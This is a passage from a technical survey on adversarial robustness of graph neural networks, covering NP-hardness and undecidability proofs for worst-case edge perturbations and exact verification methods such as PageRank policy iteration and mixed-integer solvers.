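$$\omega(P,Z) + \omega(Z,Q) - \omega(P,Q)$$

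is smaller than the detour via $Z$ between any other two points, with $\omega$ for distance. Then the new shortest tour is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$. To see why, remove $Z$ from any tour of the enlarged set. What remains is a tour of the old points, which cannot be shorter than the old optimum, and the detour saved cannot be smaller than the one via $P$ and $Q$. The guarantee is only as good as the starting tour, which in the experiments came from a conventional solver that Geisler and colleagues call near-optimal.

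They added five such points to maps of 20 to 40 points and tested a GNN that judges whether a tour of a given length exists, with the length set 2 per cent above or below the optimum. When such a tour did exist, the attack fooled the network in most cases. A second network, which predicts the tour itself, did better. On maps of 20 points, its tours after the attack were just over 2 per cent longer than the optimum, about the same as the 2.3 per cent for a simple insertion rule on unaltered maps.

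Exact labels also make it safe to train on the changed instances, because none of them is mislabelled. After ten further rounds of training that included attacked formulas, NeuroSAT's accuracy rose from 89.1 to 89.6 per cent on ordinary test formulas and from 50.0 to 54.0 per cent under attack. Ordinary training on 10 per cent more data improved neither figure. Training on attacked formulas did not improve accuracy on SATLIB, an external benchmark, where the average fell from 66.1 to 63.7 per cent, a difference within the variation between training runs.

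## Proofs that the worst case is hard to compute

A large perturbation set does not by itself make the worst case hard to find, as the example of averaging showed. Proving that no shortcut exists requires an argument that covers every possible algorithm. Complexity theory supplies such arguments, but most of them depend on an unproved conjecture.

### NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether some allowed change flips a given prediction. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a witness, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. In satisfiability, the standard example, a witness is an assignment that makes the formula true. Checking it takes one pass through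 the clauses, although finding it may take extremely long. The class coNP contains the questions whose "no" answers have such witnesses. Unsatisfiability is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would therefore solve A too, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

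To prove by reduction that a problem B is hard, one has to translate every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of B. Translating B into a hard problem does not show that B is hard. Sorting a list, for example, is easy, even though one can write it as an integer programme and integer programming is NP-hard.

### A case that sorting solves

Take a GNN with a single layer that sums over neighbours and has no ReLU. The margin between two classes at a target node $v$ is then

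$$m = \alpha + \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_u, \qquad c_u = w^{\top} x_u,$$

where $\alpha$ collects everything that comes from the node's own features and the biases, and $w$ is the difference between the weights that the two classes give to the neighbours' features. Each neighbour contributes a fixed amount $c_u$, whatever the other neighbours are. Deleting its edge lowers the margin by exactly $c_u$.

The worst $k$ deletions are therefore those with the $k$ largest positive contributions. If $\alpha = 1$ and the neighbours contribute 4, 2, 1 and −3, the margin is 5. The worst two deletions remove the 4 and the 2, which lowers the margin to −1 and flips the prediction. Additions can be ranked alongside deletions, since adding an edge to $u$ lowers the margin by $-c_u$. One sorts all fragile edges by how much each would lower the margin, takes them from the top until the budget runs out or no remaining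 edge would lower it, and repeats this for every competing class. The same list gives the robustness radius. The whole computation takes a fraction of a second, even for a paper that could link to any of the 2,707 others in Cora.

Sorting works here because the effect of each change does not depend on the others. With a second layer, the effects do depend on each other, even without ReLU, because a node two steps away contributes only if both edges on the path to it are present. Once one of these edges is deleted, deleting the other has no further effect on that node's contribution.

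ReLU breaks it within a single neighbourhood. Suppose a node has neighbours with values 3, 5, 8 and −13, and its score is the absolute value of their sum, which two ReLU units can compute because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = |a|.$$

The sum is 3, so the score is 3. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 3 lowers the score to 0. But if the edge to the neighbour with value 5 is already gone, the sum is −2, and deleting the edge to the neighbour with value 3 raises the score from 2 to 5. No fixed ranking of the edges is right for both graphs, because the same deletion helps an attacker in one and hurts the attacker in the other.

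For this reason, a greedy search, which always makes the deletion that lowers the score most, can miss the best combination. With neighbours 3, 5, 6 and −6, the score starts at 8. The greedy search deletes the 6 and then the 3, which leaves a score of 1, and any further deletion raises it. Deleting the 3 and the 5 instead leaves 6 and −6, with a score of 0.

### From subset-sum to a graph neural network

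Lu and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to prove hardness. They start from subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given set of positive integers $S = \{s_1, \dots, s_n\}$ add up to exactly a target $t$.

For each instance they build a small directed graph. The node $v$, whose prediction is under test, receives edges from $n + 1$ other nodes, $u_0$ to $u_n$. Each node has a single feature, which is $s_i$ for $u_1$ to $u_n$, $-t$ for $u_0$, and 0 for $v$. Only these $n + 1$ edges are fragile, so edges can be deleted but not added. The global budget is $n$.

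The network has two layers and two classes. Write $a$ for the sum of the features of the neighbours that $v$ still has after the deletions. The first layer computes

$$h_v^{(1)} = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a),\; \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)\big),$$

and the second layer uses only the node's own vector to compute the class scores

$$h_v^{(2)} = \big(\tfrac12,\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)\big) = \big(\tfrac12,\; |a|\big).$$

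Class 1 always scores 1/2, and class 2 scores $|a|$. All features are integers, so $|a|$ is either 0 or at least 1, and the network predicts class 1 exactly when the remaining features sum to 0. The weights are the same for every instance, because the numbers in $S$ and the target enter only through the node features.

On the original graph, $a$ is the sum of all the numbers in $S$ minus $t$. If that happens to be zero, the network predicts class 1 from the start and there is nothing to flip. One has to set these instances aside, which costs nothing, since a single addition recognises them and their answer is plainly yes. In all others the original prediction is class 2. (The printed proof speaks of robustness "with class 1" here, which must be a slip for class 2.)

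Let $S = \{3, 5, 8\}$. With $t = 13$, the original sum is 16 − 13 = 3, so the network predicts class 2. Deleting the edge to the node with value 3 leaves 5 + 8 − 13 = 0, which flips the prediction to class 1. With $t = 12$, no deletion flips the prediction. The table lists every way of keeping or deleting the edges to the three number nodes while keeping the edge from $u_0$.

| Numbers kept | Their sum | Score of class 2, t = 13 | Score of class 2, t = 12 |
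|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| 5, 8 | 13 | **0** | 1 |
| 3, 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| none | 0 | 13 | 12 |

The budget allows seven more graphs, in which the edge from $u_0$ is gone and at least one number remains. The remaining features are all positive, so the score of class 2 is at least 3 in these graphs. For $t = 12$, the score of class 2 therefore never falls below 1, and the worst-case margin is 1/2.

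The budget is $n$ rather than $n + 1$ so that the attacker cannot delete every edge. Deleting all $n + 1$ edges would leave $v$ with no neighbours, so the sum would be 0 and the prediction would flip whatever the numbers were. The answer to the constructed problem would then always be yes, and solving it would not help to solve subset-sum. With a budget of $n$, at least one edge remains. If the remaining features add up to zero, they must include that of $u_0$, since the others are all positive, and the remaining numbers must add up to $t$. Conversely, if some of the numbers add up to $t$, deleting the edges from all the other numbers flips the prediction. The attacker can therefore flip the prediction exactly when the subset-sum instance has a solution.

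Building the graph takes barely longer than reading the numbers, so a fast algorithm for finding flips would also be a fast algorithm for subset-sum. Lu and colleagues note that the argument follows earlier ones for ordinary feedforward networks, where the unknowns are the input values. So part of the difficulty comes from ReLU and would exist even without a graph.

### Mean and maximum

With mean aggregation, the same construction almost works. The mean is zero exactly when the sum is, but a nonzero sum can now give a very small score. In the example with $t = 12$, keeping 5, 8 and −12 gives a sum of 1 and a mean of 1/3. This is less than 1/2, so the network would predict class 1 even though no subset of the numbers adds up to 12. Lu and colleagues fix this by multiplying every feature by $n + 1$. The three values become 20, 32 and −48, and their mean is 4/3. Since $v$ has at most $n + 1$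 neighbours, every nonzero mean is now at least 1 in absolute value. The network is again the same for all instances.

Taking a maximum does not add numbers, so each number gets its own entry in the feature vectors. Node $u_i$ has a feature vector with $s_i$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $u_0$ has $t$ in position $n+1$. The entry-by-entry maximum then contains the numbers whose edges remain, followed by the target $t$. Two more layers add these numbers, subtract $t$ and take the absolute value. In this version, the edge from $u_0$ is not fragile.

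The drawback is that the network now grows with the instance, because its vectors need $n + 1$ entries. The proof shows that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can handle all networks with maximum aggregation, but it leaves open whether the problem is hard for any single such network. On a graph of this shape, the problem is easy for a fixed network. If the vectors have $d$ entries, each entry of the maximum is one of at most $n + 1$ values, so there are at most $(n+1)^d$ possible results. Reaching a given result requires deleting exactly those neighbours that exceed it in some entry, and counting them shows whether the budget suffices.

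### Finding a flip and proving that none exists

The question "Does some allowed change flip this prediction?" is in NP, because one can check a changed graph by counting the changed edges and running the network once. Together with the reduction from subset-sum, this makes the question NP-complete. Robustness is the opposite question, whether all allowed changes leave the prediction as it is, so it is coNP-complete. Lu and colleagues call the robustness problem NP-complete in their main text, but their appendix proves that it is coNP-complete, which is the correct term for robustness as they define it.

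The difference hardly affects the running time of an exact algorithm, because an algorithm that answers one question also answers the other. It does affect what evidence the algorithm can give for its answer. Anyone can quickly check a flip once it is found, but no comparable evidence is known for a robust prediction. The table above settles the case $t = 12$, but the same table for 100 numbers would have about 10³⁰ rows. If NP and coNP are different, as most researchers believe, some robust predictions have no short proof of robustness that a computer could check quickly. Any method that issues certificates must then fail on some robust nodes or produce certificates that are impractically long or slow to check.

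### What the subset-sum proof leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on some graphs and networks, but these may be very different from a trained network on a citation graph. The network in the proof has hand-picked weights that make it test for an exact cancellation. There is no theorem that training produces similar weights, and exact verifiers often finish within seconds on real citation graphs.

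Subset-sum is hard only when its numbers are large. For small numbers, an algorithm can keep a list of the reachable sums and extend it one number at a time. Starting from 0, the number 3 gives the sums 0 and 3. The number 5 extends them to 0, 3, 5 and 8, and the number 8 adds 11, 13 and 16. A target of 13 is therefore reachable, but 12 is not. The list never needs more than $t + 1$ entries, so the work grows as $n$ times $t$. With 100 numbers below 1,000, that means at most ten million steps. The method becomes impractical only when $t$ is very large, as with 100 numbers of 30 digits each. Few datasets have features with that many digits. Rounding the features to a few digits would make the instance easy, but it could change the answer, because a flip depends on the last digit.

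The budget also has to grow with the size of the graph. With a fixed budget of, say, two edges, the number of changed graphs is polynomial in the size of the graph, so trying them all takes polynomial time, even if that means eleven weeks on Cora. The proof uses a budget that lets the attacker delete all but one of a node's edges. The experiments with the block model showed that changes of this size are also the most likely to alter the correct label. The hardness result is therefore about computing the worst case over a set of graphs, and it holds whether or not that set is sensible.

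### Distorting a neighbourhood

Some attackers don't know which network they are up against, or even what it predicts. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, propose that such an attacker should change the target's surroundings as much as possible. They measure this by the Jaccard distance between the old and new $k$-step neighbourhoods of the target $t$,

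$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|N^k(t) \cap N'^k(t)|}{|N^k(t) \cup N'^k(t)|},$$

which is 0 if the neighbourhood stays the same and 1 if the old and new ones have no node in common. The attacker may change a limited number of edges among the target and a given set of accessible nodes. Sharma and colleagues prove that maximising $\delta$ is NP-hard even for $k = 2$.

Their proof starts from set cover, an NP-complete problem that asks whether $b$ of the given subsets together contain every item in a collection. They create one node for each subset and one for each item, and link each subset to its items. The target starts with no edges, only the target and the subset nodes are accessible, and the budget is $b$ changes. Linking the target to a subset brings that subset and its items within two steps of the target. With $b$ changes, the new neighbourhood can contain at most $b$ subset nodes and all $n$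 items, and it reaches this size only if $b$ or fewer subsets cover every item.

The reduction goes in the right direction, since it turns every set-cover instance into a distortion problem, but the proof has a gap in one detail. It takes the target's original neighbourhood to be empty, and the distance between an empty set and any other set is 1, so a single new edge would already give the maximum distortion, whatever the subsets are. The argument works if the target counts as a member of its own neighbourhood. The old neighbourhood is then $\{t\}$, the distortion is $1 - 1/|N'^2(t)|$, and a larger new neighbourhood always gives a larger distortion.

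For example, let the items be 1 to 6, the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}, and the budget 2. A greedy attacker first links the target to the largest subset, and the second edge can then add only one more item. The resulting neighbourhood, which includes the target itself, has 8 nodes, and the distortion is 0.875. Linking the target to the two smaller subsets instead reaches all six items, which gives 9 nodes and a distortion of 0.889.

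A function of a set is submodular if adding an element to a set never increases the function by more than adding it to a subset would. If such a function also never decreases as the set grows, the greedy method reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. Sharma and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't cover neighbourhood distortion in general. The distortion falls when a node from the old neighbourhood joins the new one, so the function can decrease. The distortion also falls by less if the new neighbourhood already contains many nodes that weren't in the old one, which violates submodularity.

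However, they prove these properties for sets of nodes, whereas an attacker chooses edges, and one edge can add or remove many nodes at once. The two halves of their theorem also rely on different instances. In the graphs they build from set cover, the target starts without neighbours and the attacker adds links to subsets. The distortion in these graphs is submodular and never decreases, so greedy search keeps its guarantee. Greedy search may still do well where these properties fail, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

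Neighbourhood distortion does not measure a network's output, so a prediction can stay the same when the entire neighbourhood is lost, or flip after a change that barely affects $\delta$. Sharma and colleagues consider only the neighbourhood, but their construction can be extended to predictions in a few steps. The extension adds a node $z$ linked to all the items and makes only the pairs of target and subset fragile. Features of 0 or 1 mark the target and the items. In layer 1, each subset node computes 1 if it is linked to the target and 0 otherwise. In layer 2, each item computes ReLU(1 − the sum of its neighbours' values), which is 1 if none of its subsets is linked to the target and 0 if at least one is. In layer 3, $z$ adds up these values to count the uncovered items. If class 2 scores this count and class 1 scores 1/2, the prediction for $z$ can be flipped exactly when $b$ or fewer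 subsets can cover all the items.

This network has the same weights for every instance, and all the features are 0 or 1. The general problem therefore remains hard even with small features, although they make the single-neighbourhood problem from the subset-sum proof easy. With several layers, the difficulty can come entirely from how the edges overlap.

### Changing or securing an explanation

An explainer is a method that picks out the edges most responsible for a GNN's prediction. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who tries to make the explainer replace as many of its $k$ original edges as possible while the prediction stays the same. The attacker has to keep those $k$ edges in the graph, stay within a budget and pass the power-law test on degrees. In some cases, changing two edges in the graph was enough to replace 70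 per cent of the explanation.

Li and colleagues state that finding the best such change is NP-hard, and offer a proof based on the 0-1 knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. They consider a special case with a linear classifier and an assumed explainer, in which adding a given edge pushes a fixed number of edges out of the explanation. That number is the edge's value, and the edge's effect on the classifier's score is its weight. The total weight is limited because too large a total effect would change the prediction.

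The special case is a knapsack problem, but to prove hardness it would have to be able to express every knapsack problem, or at least a family of hard ones. It can express only easy ones, because the values count edges in the explanation and by assumption add up to at most $k$. Knapsack problems with such small values are easy for the same reason as subset-sum with small numbers. For each total value from 0 to $k$, one records the smallest weight that achieves it, and updates the record item by item. This takes about $k$ steps per item, and $k$ cannot exceed the number of edges in the graph. The printed proof therefore does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true for other explainers.

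*Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for explanations that withstand changes to the graph. Each explanation is a subgraph that gives the same prediction on its own and whose removal changes the prediction. Checking these two properties takes only two runs of the network, but it is NP-hard to check that both survive any change of up to $k$ node pairs outside the subgraph. The proof reduces in the right direction, from the NP-hard problem of choosing $k$ new links that maximise a node's PageRank. Under a local budget, the method of Bojchevski and Günnemann does the check in polynomial time for the PageRank model.

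Their second theorem, that producing such a subgraph is coNP-hard, is less well supported. Showing that no suitable subgraph exists requires finding a damaging change for every candidate, but the proof guesses one subgraph and one change, which rules out only that subgraph. The proof also assumes that producing a subgraph is at least as hard as checking a given one, but an algorithm that chooses its own subgraph might avoid the ones that are hard to check.

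### All graphs at once

The problems so far have a finite number of cases, so a computer can solve them, however slowly, by trying every graph in the perturbation set. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) instead considers whether any graph, of whatever size, makes a given graph classifier produce a given output, such as exactly 0. The paper proves that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network, even with unlimited time.

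They reduce from Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable problem that Emil Post introduced in 1946. An instance is a list of tiles, each with a word on top and a word below. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same text in both rows. With the tiles (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb in both. There is no limit set in advance on how long a solution may have to be.

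Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph with two chains of nodes, one for each row, in which every node stands for a letter and extra edges mark where the tiles begin. They build a GNN that checks at each node whether its features and its neighbours' features satisfy the rules. Each violation produces a positive number, and the readout adds these numbers up. The output is 0 exactly when the graph encodes a valid solution, so an algorithm that could decide whether some graph gives 0 would also solve Post's problem. The same argument applies to robustness if the allowed inputs include graphs of unlimited size.

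This is consistent with the results on perturbation sets. A budget of changes to a given graph allows only finitely many graphs, and Sälzer and Lange, as well as Lu and colleagues, point out that such problems are decidable. For node classification, limiting the number of neighbours is enough to make the problem decidable, even if the graphs can be arbitrarily large. A network with $k$ layers uses only the part of the graph within $k$ steps of the node, which can be unfolded into a tree of depth $k$. With at most $d$ neighbours per node, there are finitely many tree shapes. For each shape, the GNN becomes an ordinary feedforward network with the node features as its inputs, and algorithms for such networks already exist. The limit on neighbours is essential. If the allowed graphs must contain a node linked to all others, that node can collect the violations just as a readout does, and the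 problem becomes undecidable again.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the precision of the numbers. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) considers networks that compute with limited-precision numbers and let every node use a summary of the whole graph. For these networks, verification is decidable but complete for NEXPTIME or its counterpart coNEXPTIME, depending on how one phrases the question. NEXPTIME is defined like NP, except that the witnesses may be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

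## Exact computation of the worst case: where it succeeds and where it stops

Exact answers are still possible even though the problem is NP-hard. An analyst can choose a model for which the problem is easy, or run a search that may take exponential time and hope that it finishes faster for trained networks on real graphs. Bojchevski and Günnemann took the first approach, using a model that predicts through personalised PageRank. For ordinary message-passing networks, several teams have built verifiers that take the second approach.

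### A margin that is linear in PageRank

The PageRank model works in two stages. A neural network first gives each node $u$ a score $H_{u,c}$ for every class $c$, using only the node's own features. The model then averages these scores over the graph, with weights from a random walk that starts at the target node $t$. At each step the walk follows a randomly chosen outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$, or jumps back to $t$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The personalised PageRank $\pi_t(u)$ is the share of its time that the walk spends at $u$. These values form row $t$ of the matrix

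$$\Pi = (1-\alpha)\,(I - \alpha D^{-1}A)^{-1},$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of out-degrees. The margin between class $y$ and a competitor $c$ is then

$$m_{y,c}(t) = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\, r_u, \qquad r_u = H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}.$$

Changing an edge alters the weights $\pi_t(u)$ but leaves every $r_u$ unchanged. If we think of $r_u$ as a reward for visiting $u$, the margin is the walk's average reward, and an attacker tries to steer the walk towards nodes with low rewards. Label propagation fits the same formula, with the known labels in place of the network's scores.

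Suppose $t$ links to $a$, while $a$ and $b$ link only to themselves. The rewards are 0 at $t$, 1 at $a$ and −2 at $b$, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The walk spends half its time at $t$ and half at $a$, so the margin is 0.5. If the attacker adds an edge from $t$ to $b$, the walk still spends half its time at $t$ but now spends a quarter at each of $a$ and $b$. The margin falls to 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the prediction flips.

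### Policy iteration under local budgets

Even with linearity, the worst case isn't easy to find, because one changed edge can redirect the walk across the whole graph. It can be found by treating the problem as a Markov decision process, in which someone chooses how a random process moves between states to maximise or minimise its total reward. Here the states are the nodes, and the choice at each node is which fragile edges to include.

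Let $x_v$ be the total reward that a walk from $v$ collects, on average, before its first jump back. It satisfies

$$x_v = r_v + \alpha \cdot (\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ to which } v \text{ links}),$$

and the margin at $t$ is $(1-\alpha)\,x_t$. In the example, $x_a = 2$, $x_b = -4$ and $x_t = 1$, which gives the margin of 0.5 again.

Policy iteration starts from any allowed graph and solves these equations for all nodes at once. At each node $v$, it then compares the value $x_j$ at the far end of every fragile edge with the current average $\mu_v$ over the nodes $v$ links to. Adding an edge to $j$ helps the attacker if $x_j$ is below $\mu_v$, and deleting one helps if $x_j$ is above it. The algorithm ranks the helpful changes by how far $x_j$ is from $\mu_v$ and makes as many as the local budget of $v$ allows, counting changes relative to the original graph.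 It then solves the equations again and repeats until its choices stop changing.

In the example, $\mu_t = 2$ and $x_b = -4$, so the algorithm adds the edge from $t$ to $b$. If an edge from $a$ to $b$ is also allowed, the algorithm adds it too. This second edge lowers $x_a$ from 2 to 0 and the margin at $t$ from −0.25 to −0.5, even though it doesn't touch $t$.

The method is exact because lowering the value at one node never raises the value at another. Each value is a fixed reward plus a positive multiple of an average of other values, so effects cannot cancel as they do in the subset-sum construction. The greedy choice at each node also finds an improvement whenever one exists. A set of neighbours has an average below $\mu_v$ exactly when the differences $x_j - \mu_v$ over the set sum to less than zero, and taking the largest gains makes that sum as low as the budget permits. When the algorithm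 stops, no node has a better allowed set of edges, so no allowed graph gives a lower value at any node.

Each round requires solving one sparse system of linear equations and some sorting. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the number of rounds is polynomial, and in their experiments a few rounds were enough for 10,000 fragile edges and took a few seconds. The values $x_v$ don't depend on the target node, so for a given ordered pair of classes, the same changed graph is the worst for every target, and one run per pair gives the worst-case margins of all nodes.

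### How many nodes pass

Bojchevski and Günnemann applied the method to three citation graphs, the largest with 19,717 papers, and set $\alpha = 0.85$. They allowed up to $\max(d - 11 + s,\, 0)$ changes to the outgoing edges of a node of degree $d$, where $s$ is the strength of the attack. At $s = 6$, the attack cannot change any outgoing edges of a node with degree five or less. At $s = 10$, it can make up to $d - 1$ changes at each node. On Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and 10,138 edges after preprocessing, these local budgets add up to more than 7,000 changes.

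The share of certified nodes fell as $s$ rose, and it was much higher when the attacker could only delete edges than when the attacker could also add them. The PageRank network had a larger certified share than label propagation at the same budgets. Because the computation is exact, it gives a changed graph that flips the prediction for every node it does not certify.

Nodes were more likely to be certified if most papers within two steps were of the same class. Lowering $\alpha$ also raised the certified share considerably and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5 per cent. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore recommend setting $\alpha$ as low as accuracy allows. However, a lower $\alpha$ makes the model rely less on the graph, so some of the gain may be over-robustness, which an exact margin cannot reveal.

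### A shared budget makes the problem hard

Policy iteration relies on each node having its own budget. With a global budget, a change at $a$ leaves fewer changes for $t$, where they might do more harm, so the choices are no longer independent.

The proof of hardness uses the link-building problem, in which one picks $k$ nodes and adds a link from each to a node $v$ so as to raise the PageRank of $v$ as much as possible. Each new link raises it, so without a limit one would simply add them all. With a limit, the benefits overlap. If $u$ links to $w$ and $w$ gets a link to $v$, some walks from $u$ already reach $v$, and a direct link from $u$ adds less. Good choices tend to be nodes that don't feed each other, which resembles the independent-set problem of finding $k$ nodes with no edges among them. Olsen proved in 2010 that link building is hard by a reduction from independent set on graphs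 where all nodes have the same degree. (The appendix of Bojchevski and Günnemann describes this reduction the wrong way round.)

Link building is a special case of PageRank optimisation with a global budget. The reward is 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere, the attacker maximises, only the edges into $v$ are fragile, and the global budget is $k$. The walk in link building restarts at a random node, while the walk in PageRank optimisation restarts at a chosen target. But a target with fixed links to all other nodes, and no links back, has the same effect after one step.

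The result is stronger than NP-hardness in two ways. First, the problem is W[1]-hard in the budget $k$, which means that, under a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, the exponent of $n$ in the running time must grow with $k$, as it does when trying all combinations of $k$ changes. Second, the problem has no fully polynomial approximation scheme, which is an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time polynomial in the graph's size and the precision. Subset-sum has such a scheme because one can round its numbers, so PageRank optimisation is harder to approximate in this sense.

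Bojchevski and Günnemann instead compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, in three steps. They first place an extra node on every fragile edge from $i$ to $j$. A walk that reaches the extra node continues to $j$ if the edge is on and returns to $i$ if it is off. They correct the reward so that this detour doesn't change the walk's total. This replaces the choice among exponentially many sets of edges at each node with one on-off choice per fragile edge.

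They then write the problem as an optimisation over flows, where an edge's flow is how often the walk uses it. All edges that leave node $i$ carry the same flow, $x_i/d_i$, where $x_i$ is now the number of visits to $i$ and $d_i$ is its number of possible outgoing edges. Dividing the flow through changed edges by $x_i/d_i$ therefore counts the changes at $i$, and a linear constraint can enforce the local budget. Edges from different nodes carry different flows, so counting changes across the whole graph requires products of variables, which make the problem hard to solve.

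The last step replaces those products with a single linear constraint. A changed edge at node $i$ now counts as only $x_i/\bar{x}_i$ of a change against the global budget, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the largest value that $x_i$ could take in any allowed graph. Policy iteration computes $\bar{x}_i$, with one run per node. If the walk visits $i$ a quarter as often as it could, changing an edge there counts as a quarter of a change. The attacker in the relaxed problem can therefore do everything a real attacker can, and sometimes more. A positive bound is a certificate, but a negative bound leaves the node undecided unless the graph obtained from the relaxed solution flips the prediction.

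On random samples of 150 test nodes, with deletions only, the relaxation certified considerably more nodes under a global budget than the exact method did under local budgets alone. The running time grew in proportion to the number of edges.

### Message passing as a mixed-integer programme

In a message-passing network, weights can be negative and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Lowering one node's value may therefore raise another's, so policy iteration no longer works. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem into a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

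Each fragile edge gets a variable $A$ that is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if not. The difficulty is that the message along the edge is a product, $p = A\,x$, where $x$ is a feature of the sending node. If $x$ always lies between $\ell$ and $u$, with $\ell \le 0 \le u$, four linear inequalities can express the product:

$$\ell A \le p \le uA, \qquad x - u(1-A) \;\le\; p \;\le\; x - \ell(1-A).$$

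The left pair of inequalities forces $p = 0$ when $A = 0$, and the right pair forces $p = x$ when $A = 1$. Similar inequalities describe each ReLU, with another 0-1 variable indicating whether its input is positive.

A solver handles such a programme by branch and bound. It first lets the 0-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and can lower the minimum margin but not raise it. If this minimum is positive, no allowed graph flips the prediction. Otherwise the solver fixes one variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeats the calculation in each. It stops once it finds a graph with a negative margin or has a positive lower bound on the margin in every branch.

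The tightness of the bounds $\ell$ and $u$ affects how much branching the solver needs. For a message with $x = 1$ and a half-present edge, $A = 0.5$, the inequalities allow $p$ to range from −4 to 5 when the bounds are −10 and 10, but only from 0 to 1 when the bounds are −1 and 2. Loose bounds let the relaxed problem reach low margins that no real graph produces.

Hojny and colleagues tighten the bounds by using the budget. The basic method finds the lowest possible sum at a node by adding every negative contribution from any node in the graph, as if all of them could become neighbours at once. "Static" tightening starts from the actual neighbours and allows only as many changes as the node's budget. "Aggressive" tightening recalculates the bounds during branching, when some edges are fixed and part of the budget is used. In their six-node example, a budget of three changes narrows one node's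 range from [−9, 9] to [−4, 9]. After the solver has fixed four edges and used two of the three changes, the range is [−1, 4].

SCIP-MPNN determined whether deleting edges could flip the predictions of two-layer networks for all 6,020 nodes in Cora and CiteSeer, another citation graph. The tests allowed up to ten deletions in total and five at any node. Even the basic version took about a tenth of a second per node, and tightening gave no further gain. Within these limits, 2,223 of the 2,708 predictions on Cora and 2,917 of the 3,312 on CiteSeer could not be flipped. Each node was tested against only one fixed competing class, so these figures overstate how many predictions would hold against all competing classes.

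Graph classification was much harder. The team used three-layer networks on MUTAG and ENZYMES, allowed edge additions as well as deletions, and limited each instance to two hours. They varied the local attack strength $s$ and used global budgets from 1 to 10 per cent of the edges. The table gives the number of ENZYMES instances that the open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver Gurobi settled.

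| Local strength | Instances | SCIP, basic | SCIP, static | Gurobi, basic | Gurobi, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 5,915 | 5,579 | 5,831 | 5,892 | 5,895 |
| s = 3 | 5,855 | 4,149 | 4,977 | 5,549 | 5,524 |
| s = 4 | 5,901 | 3,003 | 4,012 | 5,125 | 5,290 |

At $s = 2$, static tightening cut SCIP's average time from 606 to 231 seconds. The local budgets in these tests allow fewer changes than the global budgets suggest. A node's edges can change only if its degree is less than $s$ below the highest degree in the graph, and changing an undirected edge requires budget at both ends. At $s = 2$, only pairs of the best-connected nodes can change. At $s = 4$, more pairs can change, and basic SCIP solves only half of the instances.

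Tightening the bounds further barely reduces the solving time. On the 44 robust MUTAG instances at $s = 2$, Hojny and colleagues also calculated bounds by solving a separate linear programme for each variable. This took 6,045 seconds per instance on average and reduced the solving time only from 336 to 332 seconds.

The answers are exact only up to the solver's arithmetic. Gurobi reported some problems as infeasible although SCIP had found valid solutions. Slightly changing one constraint fixed this, but Gurobi then often returned solutions that violated the constraints. Hojny and colleagues excluded the instances where the solvers disagreed, which removed 85 of 6,000 ENZYMES instances at $s = 2$ and 291 of 1,880 MUTAG instances.

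### GNNev and RobLight

SCIP-MPNN handles only networks that sum over neighbours. Liu and colleagues' verifier, GNNev, also handles networks that take the mean or maximum, for which no exact method existed before. It solves a sequence of relaxed constraint problems, reusing work from each one in the next. If a relaxed problem has no solution, the full problem has none either, and the prediction is robust. Liu and colleagues tested GNNev on Amazon and Yelp data for fraud detection, and on molecules and proteins.

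Lu and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with a depth-first search in a tool called RobLight. At the start, every fragile edge is "unknown". The search then calls a fast routine, which they call a partial oracle, that answers "flip", "no flip" or "don't know". The oracle first gives every unknown edge its original state and runs the network once. If the prediction has flipped, the search is over. Otherwise the oracle calculates a lower and an upper bound for every feature of every node, layer by layer, that hold however the unknown edges turn out. If the lower bound for the predicted class is at least the upper bound for every competitor, this part of the search contains no flip. (The printed condition has the two classes the wrong way round.)

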